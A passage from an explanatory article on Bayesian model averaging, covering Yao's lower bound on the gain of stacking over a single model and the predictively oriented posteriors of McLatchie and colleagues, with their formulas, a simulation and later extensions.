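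Yao gives a lower bound on how much stacking can gain over the best single model. Suppose that on every observation the best model beats the others by at least L in log score, and that the model that is most often best is best on a share ρ of observations. The gain per observation is then at least L(1 − ρ) − ln K, where K is the number of models. For a fair coin and two models that put the probability of heads at 1% and 99%, L is 4.6 and ρ is 0.5, so the bound is 1.60, and the actual gain is 1.61. If the models instead put it at 40% and 60%, L is only 0.4 and the bound is negative, so it is uninformative, though the actual gain is 0.02. Averaging helps most when the models are very different and each is right about different cases. Yao therefore advises building a few good, dissimilar models instead of including hundreds of weak ones.

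### Posteriors built for prediction

The same idea also applies to the parameters inside one model. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from a known way of writing Bayes' theorem as an optimization. Let Q be any distribution over the parameter θ. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimizes

−(1/n) Σ [average over Q of ln p(xᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n.

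The second term penalizes Q for moving away from the prior, and it matters less and less as n grows. The first term then dominates, and the way to minimize it is to put all the probability on the best single value of θ. The predictively oriented posterior swaps the logarithm and the average:

−(1/n) Σ ln [average over Q of p(xᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n.

This scores Q's forecast as a whole, so Q stays spread out if a mixture of parameter values forecasts better than any one value. If θ is the label of a model on a list, and the models have no other parameters, the first formula gives BMA's weights and the second gives stacking with a slight pull towards the prior. The mixture that Liu and colleagues use to warn of a false model works in the same way.

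In one simulation the outcome depended on two variables, and the effect of the second was randomly +2 or −2 for each observation. An equal mixture of two regressions can describe this, but no single regression can. The predictively oriented posterior recovered the mixture, whereas a generalized Bayesian posterior that scores parameter values one at a time could not. McLatchie and colleagues prove that in large samples their method forecasts better than such posteriors whenever a mixture predicts better than every single parameter value, and almost as well when the model is true. If some mixture matches the truth exactly, the method's prediction intervals also have the right coverage in the limit. If none does, a gap between the forecasts and the truth remains however much data the analyst collects.

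They argue that this is closer to how scientists think about uncertainty. For years, measurements of the universe's expansion rate have disagreed with the rate that the standard cosmological model predicts. An ordinary posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the model's best-fitting parameters as data accumulate, but more data of the same kind would not make a cosmologist more confident that the model is right.

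Unlike a standard Bayesian posterior, the posterior in this method cannot be updated when a new observation arrives, so the analyst must recompute it from scratch. It also has no formula, even for simple models, and researchers have had to approximate it with a specialized simulation. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation that ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can sample. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the approach to models whose unknown is a whole curve.
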